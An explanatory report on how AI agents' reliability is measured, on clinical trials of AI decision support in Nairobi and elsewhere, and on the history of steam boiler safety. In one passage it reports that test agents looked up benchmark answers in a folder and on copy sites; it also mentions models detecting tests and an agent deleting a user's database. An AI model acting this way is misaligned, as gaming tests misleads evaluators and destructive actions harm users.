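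The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks in which an agent must browse the web, read files and combine what it finds into a short answer. People typically get more than 90 percent of them right. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It must follow the airline's rules as it exchanges messages with a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The researchers used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24.

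The procedure had six parts.

1. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the researchers switched off the random choice of tokens, so that the software always picked the most probable one. Results can still vary, because processors round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which can change with the load on the server.
2. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five versions of each instruction with the typos, abbreviations and half-sentences that real users produce.
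3. The test software made some of the agent's tool calls fail, as if a website had timed out or refused the connection.
4. It also changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".
5. After each task, the agent had to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.
6. GPT-4o read the record of what the agent had done and flagged broken rules, such as a refund larger than the fare.

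### How the consistency score works

The main consistency score uses p, the share of an agent's attempts at a task that succeed. The variation between attempts is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when half of them succeed. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs on a task has p = 0.8, so it scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. The researchers average the scores over all tasks.

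| Successes in five runs | Score |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results page, an earlier version of the formula gave every mixed result a zero, so an agent that succeeded four times in five got the same score as one that succeeded three times in five. Four readers independently reported the mistake, and the final paper corrects it.

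The score measures agreement between attempts, so an agent that fails all five times also gets 1. The least accurate of the 15 agents completed 16.7 percent of its tasks but scored 0.80, higher than ten more accurate agents.

Five runs are also too few to reveal occasional failures. An agent that fails a task once in 20 attempts will pass all five runs 77 percent of the time and get a perfect score. An agent that succeeds at random half the time will score 0.2 on average instead of zero, because its five results sometimes agree by luck.

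### Errors over many steps

The consistency score compares whole attempts. A separate calculation shows why long tasks are difficult even for an agent that seldom makes a mistake. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To finish 90 percent of such tasks, the agent could make only about one error in 950 steps.

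This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. In practice, agents often see an error message and try something else. An agent that repaired half of its errors would complete about 61 percent of the tasks. Some errors, such as sending the wrong prescription to a pharmacy, are harder to repair. An engineer who needs to know how an agent performs over 100 steps should test it on tasks of that length, because success on single steps only roughly predicts success on the whole task.

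### What the researchers found

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability (the average of consistency, robustness and predictability) rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its attempts differ more. The results also depended heavily on the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a combined consistency score of 0.61 on one set of tasks and 0.84 on the other.

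When the instructions were reworded, agents kept between 76 and 96 percent of their accuracy, depending on the agent, averaged over both sets of tasks. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey earlier experiments in which answers also changed with the order of the information or the addition of irrelevant details. They distinguish inability from performance that looks adequate but is unstable. A single test can reveal inability, but detecting instability requires several versions of the same question. Most of the models in their survey are old, but the Princeton results show that sensitivity to wording persisted in 2026.

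Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats. However, few of the tool failures would have reached the agents. The test software interfered with 20 percent of calls, but according to the published procedure it then retried each of them up to three times, with successive success chances of 30, 50 and 70 percent, so only about 2 percent of all calls would have ended in an error that the agent had to deal with.

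The results for predictability were mixed. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. But an agent that is right 80 percent of the time and reports 80 percent confidence on every task is calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't show which tasks it got wrong. The researchers also measured discrimination, the probability that an agent is more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate, which completed 80 percent of its tasks, scored only 0.54. This is a serious problem for any hospital that plans to let a model handle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a doctor.

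Safety improved most clearly. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time.

### Whether greater capability would be enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that equally accurate agents can behave very differently. In their results, two agents each completed about half of their tasks. One scored 0.55 for consistent outcomes and kept 96 percent of its accuracy when the instructions changed, while the other scored 0.67 but kept only 87 percent. This difference is part of their reply to the objection that capable models will become reliable anyway. They accept that a model that gets everything right is perfectly consistent and can be fully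 confident in every answer, but they point out that current models are far from perfect.

The objection is still stronger than they allow. Across the 15 agents on the results page, overall reliability has a correlation of about 0.92 with accuracy, so ranking the agents by accuracy alone would give almost the same order. Part of this correlation is built into the formula. An agent with an overall accuracy of 95 percent scores at least (2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81 for consistent outcomes, however its failures are spread across tasks.

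The scoring also makes progress look slower than it was. A weak agent can score well by failing consistently, and the robustness score compares each agent only with its own normal accuracy. The least accurate agent, at 16.7 percent, therefore started with an overall reliability of 0.69, which left less room for improvement in reliability than in accuracy. The finding that reliability "lags" accuracy depends partly on this scoring method.

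High accuracy doesn't show how harmful the remaining failures are, or whether anyone can predict them. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time must score at least 0.96 for consistent outcomes. But if the other 1 percent are wrong doses of a blood thinner, a hospital will care much less about that score than about how serious the errors are and whether the agent's confidence drops before it makes one. As models improve, the measures of discrimination and harm are likely to stay useful for longer than the consistency score.

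### Limits of the study

The experiments used two sets of tasks, which cover little of what agents do. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, a single task changes the accuracy by almost four percentage points. The researchers used one set of supporting software for each set of tasks, and different software might have changed the results. They did not test deliberate attacks. They also switched off the random choice of tokens, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in products that leave it on. GPT-4o, which judged the violations, makes mistakes.

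The models are also several generations old as of December 2026. The study does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so its results may not apply to them.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have given warning of real failures, including the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database by Replit's coding agent. Testing how badly an agent's errors can damage data might well have exposed that risk. But they matched known incidents to their measurements afterwards and did not test the agents involved, so their conclusion is plausible but unconfirmed. They also recommend stricter requirements for agents that act alone than for those whose work a person approves. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10 percent of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting alone, though trials with users are needed to show how well people catch such failures.

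### Asking the same question many times

Five runs give only a rough idea of how often an agent fails at a particular task. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* describes an experiment that collected up to 100 answers to each prompt. Some of the prompts asked for dangerous or illegal help. The first model tested, a small one from Google, gave unacceptable answers 5.5 percent of the time with random token choice switched off and 7.6 percent of the time at the most random setting.

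The experiment then compared four models on about 225 prompts. With three answers per prompt, 81.7 percent of model-prompt pairs produced no failures. With 20 to 100 answers, failures appeared on prompts that had seemed safe, and some models switched between refusing a request and complying with it. Models with similar scores on the short test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

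The short test missed so much because a prompt that causes a failure once in 20 answers has an 86 percent chance of producing three good answers in a row, but less than a 1 percent chance of producing 100. Short tests therefore underestimate the number of prompts that can cause a failure, but the paper's conclusion that they systematically underestimate the failure rate goes too far. An average over many prompts with three answers each is less precise than one with 100 answers each, but it is not biased downwards. The models tested were small or old, so the experiment is better evidence for the method than for the behaviour of current products.

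*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test from Google DeepMind, has 544 prompts, some with images, on elementary tasks that people find easy. The prompts form 136 families of four, so the test checks small variations of a task as well as repeated attempts. Rojas (2026) reports the results in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. When one right answer in several attempts was enough, the top twelve models scored between 99.3 and 100 percent. When every answer had to be right, the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded on just over 92 percent of the families.

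Astra therefore gave at least one wrong answer in about one family in 13. The failure rate per answer is much lower, because one wrong answer is enough to fail a whole family. If each family required 20 answers and failures were independent, Astra's result would correspond to about one wrong answer in 250, which is still a lot for questions this easy. Most of the inconsistency among the 18 models occurred in basic visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped only a little. A hospital should be particularly careful with tasks that involve reading charts or scanned forms.

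Companies that compare models have begun to run similar checks. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, includes a test of whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are moved or reworded, or when the question is negated.

### How often models guess

A consistent model can be consistently wrong, so it also matters whether it declines to answer when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with factual questions on subjects such as health, law and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals.

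Claude Fable 5.2 had the best overall result in the latest version, answering 79 percent of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis measured a similar share of wrong answers among missed questions, 59 percent, for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 percent.

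The same calculation gives rates for two earlier models, from the April and September results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Share of missed questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October. But the change lowered most models' scores, so it is unlikely to be the only reason Fable improved. Google's progress also suggests that developers can reduce guessing when they try. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's overall improvement to fewer hallucinations.

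A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8 percent, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Not every wrong answer is a guess, since a model may have learned a falsehood from its training text.

The best balance between answering and abstaining depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile whenever a model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Under the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a hospital that wants answers only above 90 percent confidence should deduct nine points instead. Fable 5.2, with 79 percent of answers right and 12 percent wrong, would then score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. A hypothetical model with 50 percent right and only 2 percent wrong would score 50 − 9 × 2 = 32. Anyone choosing a model for a critical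 use should therefore set the penalty before looking at the ranking.

### Whether tests measure what they claim

A test score is useful only if the test measures the ability it is meant to measure, a property called construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences that presented tests of language models. It found common weaknesses in how the articles defined an ability, chose tasks to represent it and scored the results. Only about 16 percent of the articles used statistical tests to compare models, so some of the reported differences may be due to chance. The review includes a checklist for designing better tests.

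*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two ways to check validity. Scores on different tests of the same ability should agree, and they should agree less with scores on tests of something else. Princeton's overall reliability score does poorly on both checks, because the same agent can score very differently on GAIA and τ-bench, and the score follows accuracy closely. It is safer to treat the score as a description of how an agent did on particular tasks than as a fixed property of the model.

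Errors in the official answers are a more basic problem. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a widely used set of 2,500 expert-level questions, cites an audit that judged about 30 percent of its chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. Artificial Analysis now also uses a revised set of 1,000 of its questions. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks from τ-bench, the agents' accuracy and calibration both improved, because the faulty answers had made some agents look overconfident when they were right. Wrong official answers also limit how low a failure rate a test can show. If 2 percent of them are wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail once in 50 questions, and however many questions the test has, it can't show that the model fails less than once in 1,000.

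Agents can also look up a benchmark's answers. The Princeton team found that its agents had access to a folder containing GAIA's official answers and often went straight to websites that hosted copies. The team blocked both routes for the final version. It also found that the agents had failed every task with an Excel file because of missing software, which was unrelated to the models. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* warns that in working products, engineers may also blame a model for a fault in one of its tools.

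Keeping test questions private makes it harder for developers to train models on them. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private questions more weight and dropped a well-known science test on which the best models' scores were no longer informative. But even when the questions are private, a model may still detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use.

A hospital could avoid many of these problems by writing private questions based on its own records, having two clinicians check each answer, and repeating the test whenever the supplier updates the model. It should ask each question several times and in several wordings. If it asks 600 questions five times each, it cannot treat the 3,000 answers as independent results, because a model that answers one question about kidney disease correctly five times may still fail on the next question. Repeating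 questions measures how consistent the model's answers are, but the hospital needs more questions to find out how widely the model works.

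## Trials with clinicians, patients and other users

A hospital that tests a model on its own set of questions learns how often the answers are wrong, but not what happens to patients when doctors use those answers. A randomised trial can measure that directly. It assigns the model at random, so a later difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the model. This holds even if nobody knows how the model works, so trials are the strongest evidence against the claim that critical uses need more basic research.

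### Clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record of each visit while the clinician fills it in. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow mark comes with advice the clinician can ignore. A red mark opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes every decision.

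In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report a trial in which Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. They count 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The reductions per visit were this large because errors were common. Judging by these figures, the raters found a diagnostic error in about a third of the visits without the tool and a treatment error in more than half.

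However, the raters saw only the written record. If a clinician asked about a symptom but didn't write down the answer, the raters could not give credit for it, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to fill such gaps. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

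OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters, and helped analyse the results and write the paper. The raters didn't know which visits involved the tool, so it would have been hard for them to favour it, but researchers with less interest in the outcome still needed to confirm the result.

### Effects on patients' health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reported a randomised trial of AI Consult that focused on patients' health. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

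The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Six Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 percent). But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI tool. The plausible range was from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial does not establish that the tool helped.

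The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, which can happen when clinics differ in how sick their patients are and the two groups are unevenly spread among the clinics. A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 1 of 100 (1%) | 9 of 600 (1.5%) |
| Both | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

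The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic with more failures. Patients were also unevenly split in the real trial, where one clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, and another contributed 90 with and 585 without. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but each estimate was very uncertain.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. They also examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 percent mostly or definitely appropriate and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of these cases. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, at least 634 of which involved advice they had rated appropriate. Ignoring good advice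 was therefore more common in these clinics than following bad advice.

Better treatment plans did not clearly lead to better health, and the trial can't show why. About 98 percent of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work. The researchers planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2 percent to 1 percent, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Still, clinicians made better decisions with a tool whose workings nobody can fully explain, and the trial found no sign of harm. That supports the reply to the third assertion, at least for a model that advises a clinician on everyday illnesses.

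### Microsoft's simulated cases

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents as if they were a panel of doctors. For each case, the system had to choose which questions to ask, which tests to order, and when it had enough information to make a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system was right on 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36 percent for general doctors with reference materials. On cases from emergency departments, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), gives the number of hard cases as 304 and the doctors' score without reference materials as 22 percent. It also cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally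 handle such cases, and neither took part.

These results are impressive, but they come from written cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. A real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or refuse a test. Journals also choose cases because they are unusual, so the study gives little idea of how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a cold. No doctor had to decide whether to believe the system's diagnosis, either. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, makes a similar point about an earlier study in *Science* in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. He describes that study's task as giving a second opinion, "not real-time decision-making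 or patient management".

Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could answer some of these questions.

### Members of the public

Results can change completely when real people use a model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to imagine the problem was their own, name the conditions that might explain it, and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a health website.

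When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming conditions.

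The conversations show where the information went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full description | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss occurred because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only some of the necessary information. The rest occurred because people didn't recognise the right answer. A model suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third of the suggestions were correct. Participants' final lists of conditions were hardly more accurate. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the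 other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did. They also did well in different scenarios than people did. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore misjudge how often it fails and in which situations.

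The researchers collected their data on the three models between August and October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. A model with better medical knowledge could help people choose what to do, since the three models alone got that right only about half the time. It would do little to help them name conditions, which the models alone already did almost perfectly. A newer model might help more by asking better questions and giving one clear recommendation, but finding out would take another trial with real people.

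The user's training probably matters too. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 medical students with access to a model got 77.5 percent of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4 percent for 34 students without one. Medical students are better able than laypeople to judge which details to mention and which suggested diagnosis fits those details.

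### Whether doctors catch wrong advice

Hospitals often justify using a language model by saying that a doctor checks its output, but the evidence that doctors catch its mistakes is mixed.

In three trials, doctors using a model did not clearly outperform the model alone, as they should have if they had kept its good advice and rejected the bad. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which half of 50 physicians had access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that could be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored higher than both groups. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later randomised trials, from 2025 and 2026, in which doctors improved with a model's help but did not clearly outperform the model alone.

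A more direct test is to give doctors wrong advice on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 percent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for those given correct recommendations, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about twice as large.

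Every group in the trial had a model, so the trial does not show that wrong advice is worse than no advice. Some physicians may have scored lower only because they did not receive a correct answer that the others did. But the trial does show that the quality of the advice still mattered after physicians had taken a course on AI.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for automation bias on 72 physicians using ChatGPT-5.1. They again planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on medical tests and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light. The score was the average rating from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range from 1.4 to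 13.9.

This is encouraging, but the test may have been easier than real use. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When a model makes a mistake on its own, other models often make it too, and the traffic light could then be green for a wrong diagnosis. The cues that Qazi and colleagues used should be tested on errors that models make on their own.

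In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin disease, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. There was no control group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the question a second time.

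In 48 cases the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these cases, or 65 percent. They gave it up in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the model's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support. Developers add sources so that users can check an answer, but here a source that seemed to fit made a wrong answer more persuasive. The numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible, so the sources may not be the whole explanation.

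These results allow a rough estimate of what review is worth:

errors that get through = model's error rate × share that the reviewer misses

If reviewers miss 35 percent of errors, a model that is wrong once in 100 cases will still cause an error about once in 285. This roughly threefold reduction is useful, but far less than the factor of 100 or 1,000 that a safety case might need. The 35 percent is also optimistic because it comes from physicians who had already worked out the right answer themselves, which a doctor signing a draft at the end of a long shift may not have done.

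Some tools make far fewer errors for reviewers to catch. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an image-reading system, not a language model. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those it led a pathologist into an error. That is about 0.2 percent of all readings but 10 percent of the readings the system got wrong, and only the second figure measures how well people review.

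The trials with planted errors have a related weakness, because an attentive doctor soon has reason to be suspicious when half of the advice is wrong. A reviewer has much less reason to stay alert if the model is right 99 times in 100, so better models could make reviewers less likely to catch the errors that remain.

### Operators outside medicine

Clinical trials are only indirect evidence about people who run power plants, grids, aircraft or weapons, but people outside medicine also over-rely on machines. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey traced over-reliance in aviation, medicine and the military to the limits of human attention. That review covered older automated systems, which did not give fluent explanations with their advice.

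Operators may find advice easier or harder to check than doctors do. A grid engineer who gets advice on two planned repairs can often test it in a simulation, while a doctor may have no quick way to verify a diagnosis. But a pilot or a reactor operator may have to decide in seconds. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) offers limited evidence on time pressure from an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images with an AI system's help. They gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. A plant operator who wants to rely on human review should run a comparable experiment in a control-room simulator, with realistic alarms and a realistic share of wrong advice.

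### Rare harms

A trial may show no harm only because it is too small. In the Nairobi trial, reviewers linked no serious harm to the tool among about 4,700 patients. By the rule of three, that result excludes only rates of serious harm above roughly one in 1,600. If the tool seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, a trial of this size would have a 63 percent chance of including no such case.

Detecting such a harm is harder still when it also happens without the tool. Suppose that one patient in 10,000 dies after a missed diagnosis under ordinary care, and that the tool doubles this to two. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, a trial needs about

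7.85 × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₂ − p₁)² patients in each group

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, this gives 7.85 × 0.0003/0.00000001, or about 235,000 patients per group.

The formula treats patients as independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by making their planned trial 1.5 times as large. The same increase here brings the total to about 706,000 patients, more than 70 times as many as they enrolled. Penda sees a little over 1,000 patients a day, so a trial of this size would take nearly two years even if every patient took part. Statisticians estimated that Agweyu and colleagues' trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare outcomes such as deaths, and the organisers decided not to extend it.

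Hospitals could look for rare harms after a trial by monitoring everyone who uses the tool. This would cover enough people to detect them, but without random assignment it is harder to tell whether the tool caused a death. Some harms also take longer than 14 days to appear. Agweyu and colleagues raise the possibility that clinicians who rely on a model for years could lose some of their skill.

### Other clinics and new versions

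A trial's result depends on the setting as well as the tool. Penda's clinics are private and urban, with electronic records and regular audits, and Agweyu and colleagues caution that the results may differ in rural or public clinics. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, for whom a mistake could be most dangerous.

How Penda managed its staff also mattered. In the first month of the earlier Penda study, clinicians with AI Consult left only slightly fewer of its serious warnings unresolved than clinicians who never saw the warnings. Penda then coached its staff and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues, and they began to act on the warnings more often. A clinic that bought the same software without the coaching might get little from it.

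The model also changes. The trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and by the time its results appeared in June 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. A newer model will probably give better advice on average, but the trial does not show whether the newer model makes new kinds of mistakes or whether clinicians are more likely to believe them. A science of failures would be useful even to someone who trusts trials, because it could indicate which changes to a model are small enough for the old result to still apply.

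Without it, clinics can still make a partial check. Penda built a "shadow mode" in which AI Consult runs on real visits but shows the clinician nothing. A clinic could run a new version in this mode alongside the old one and have doctors review the visits where their advice differs. This would reveal many changes in the advice before they affected any patient, but not how clinicians would respond to the new advice.

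## How earlier engineering fields came to understand their failures

Trials are only one way people have made a technology safer without fully understanding it. Steam boilers, suspension bridges, jet airliners and medicines all came into use before anyone understood some of the ways they could fail. Experiments, rules, inspection and generous design margins helped reduce the harm, to different degrees in each field.

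### Steam boilers

James Watt and Matthew Boulton built engines that ran on steam at low pressure, 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made the engines more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt thought the risk of explosion was unacceptable. After Watt's patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, which became common on American rivers. Leveson's *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992; reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021) cites an official estimate that 233 explosions on US steamboats killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

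Engineers added valves that released steam when the pressure rose too high, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt when a boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson attributes this to engineers not knowing what went on inside a boiler and assuming that careful people would run it. Crews had little training, and owners could get more work out of an engine by overriding the safety devices.

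The steam engine is one of LeCun's examples of an invention that came before its theory. That theory, thermodynamics, explained how efficient an engine could be. It grew out of work that the French engineer Sadi Carnot published in 1824. In modern terms, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − (temperature of the cold side)/(temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 1 − 313/423, or 26 percent. The formula does not include the thickness of the boiler, so it can't predict when the boiler will burst. That takes a different calculation:

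stress in the wall = pressure × radius/thickness

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes a typical boiler on the western rivers as 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch wrought iron. At 110 pounds per square inch, the stress in its wall was 110 × 21/0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. Good wrought iron broke at roughly 50,000, so the boiler seemed to have a safety factor of about five. But rivet holes weakened the plates, rust made them thinner, and iron loses most of its strength when it is red hot. To prevent explosions, engineers had to learn about iron, rivets and water levels.

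In 1830 an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis. The US Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, ran careful experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. Langlois and colleagues describe three results that contradicted common beliefs.

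- Water in a hot boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen, so exploding hydrogen was not the cause.
- A boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure.
- Injecting water into very hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, although many people thought it caused explosions.

Bache's team ruled out several wrong explanations using regularities they found by experiment. They did this without thermodynamics, whose two main laws date from about 1850.

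The results reached steamboat engineers slowly. The Institute printed only 500 copies of its report, and they went on arguing about the causes of explosions until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from it. Meanwhile, boatbuilders made progress without the theory. Crews knew that explosions tended to follow low water in the boiler, and most explosions happened at or near a dock. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the main engine, so it stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept burning. Just before 1852, many boats got a separate pump that kept the water flowing.

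The government-funded research also led to a safety device that apparently worked badly. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the Evans safety guard, which used a metal alloy with a low melting point to warn of overheating. The Treasury had installed it on hundreds of steamboats by 1855, but chemists struggled to make an alloy that melted at the right temperature. Engineers on the boats called the guards "intolerable nuisances", and their resistance ended the device's use by the early 1860s.

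### What the steamboat laws achieved

Alabama passed a steamboat inspection law in 1826, and other states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes these laws as virtually ineffective, because each applied only to travel within one state. Congress passed a national law in 1838, but it gave inspectors no criteria, and their only income was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat they inspected.

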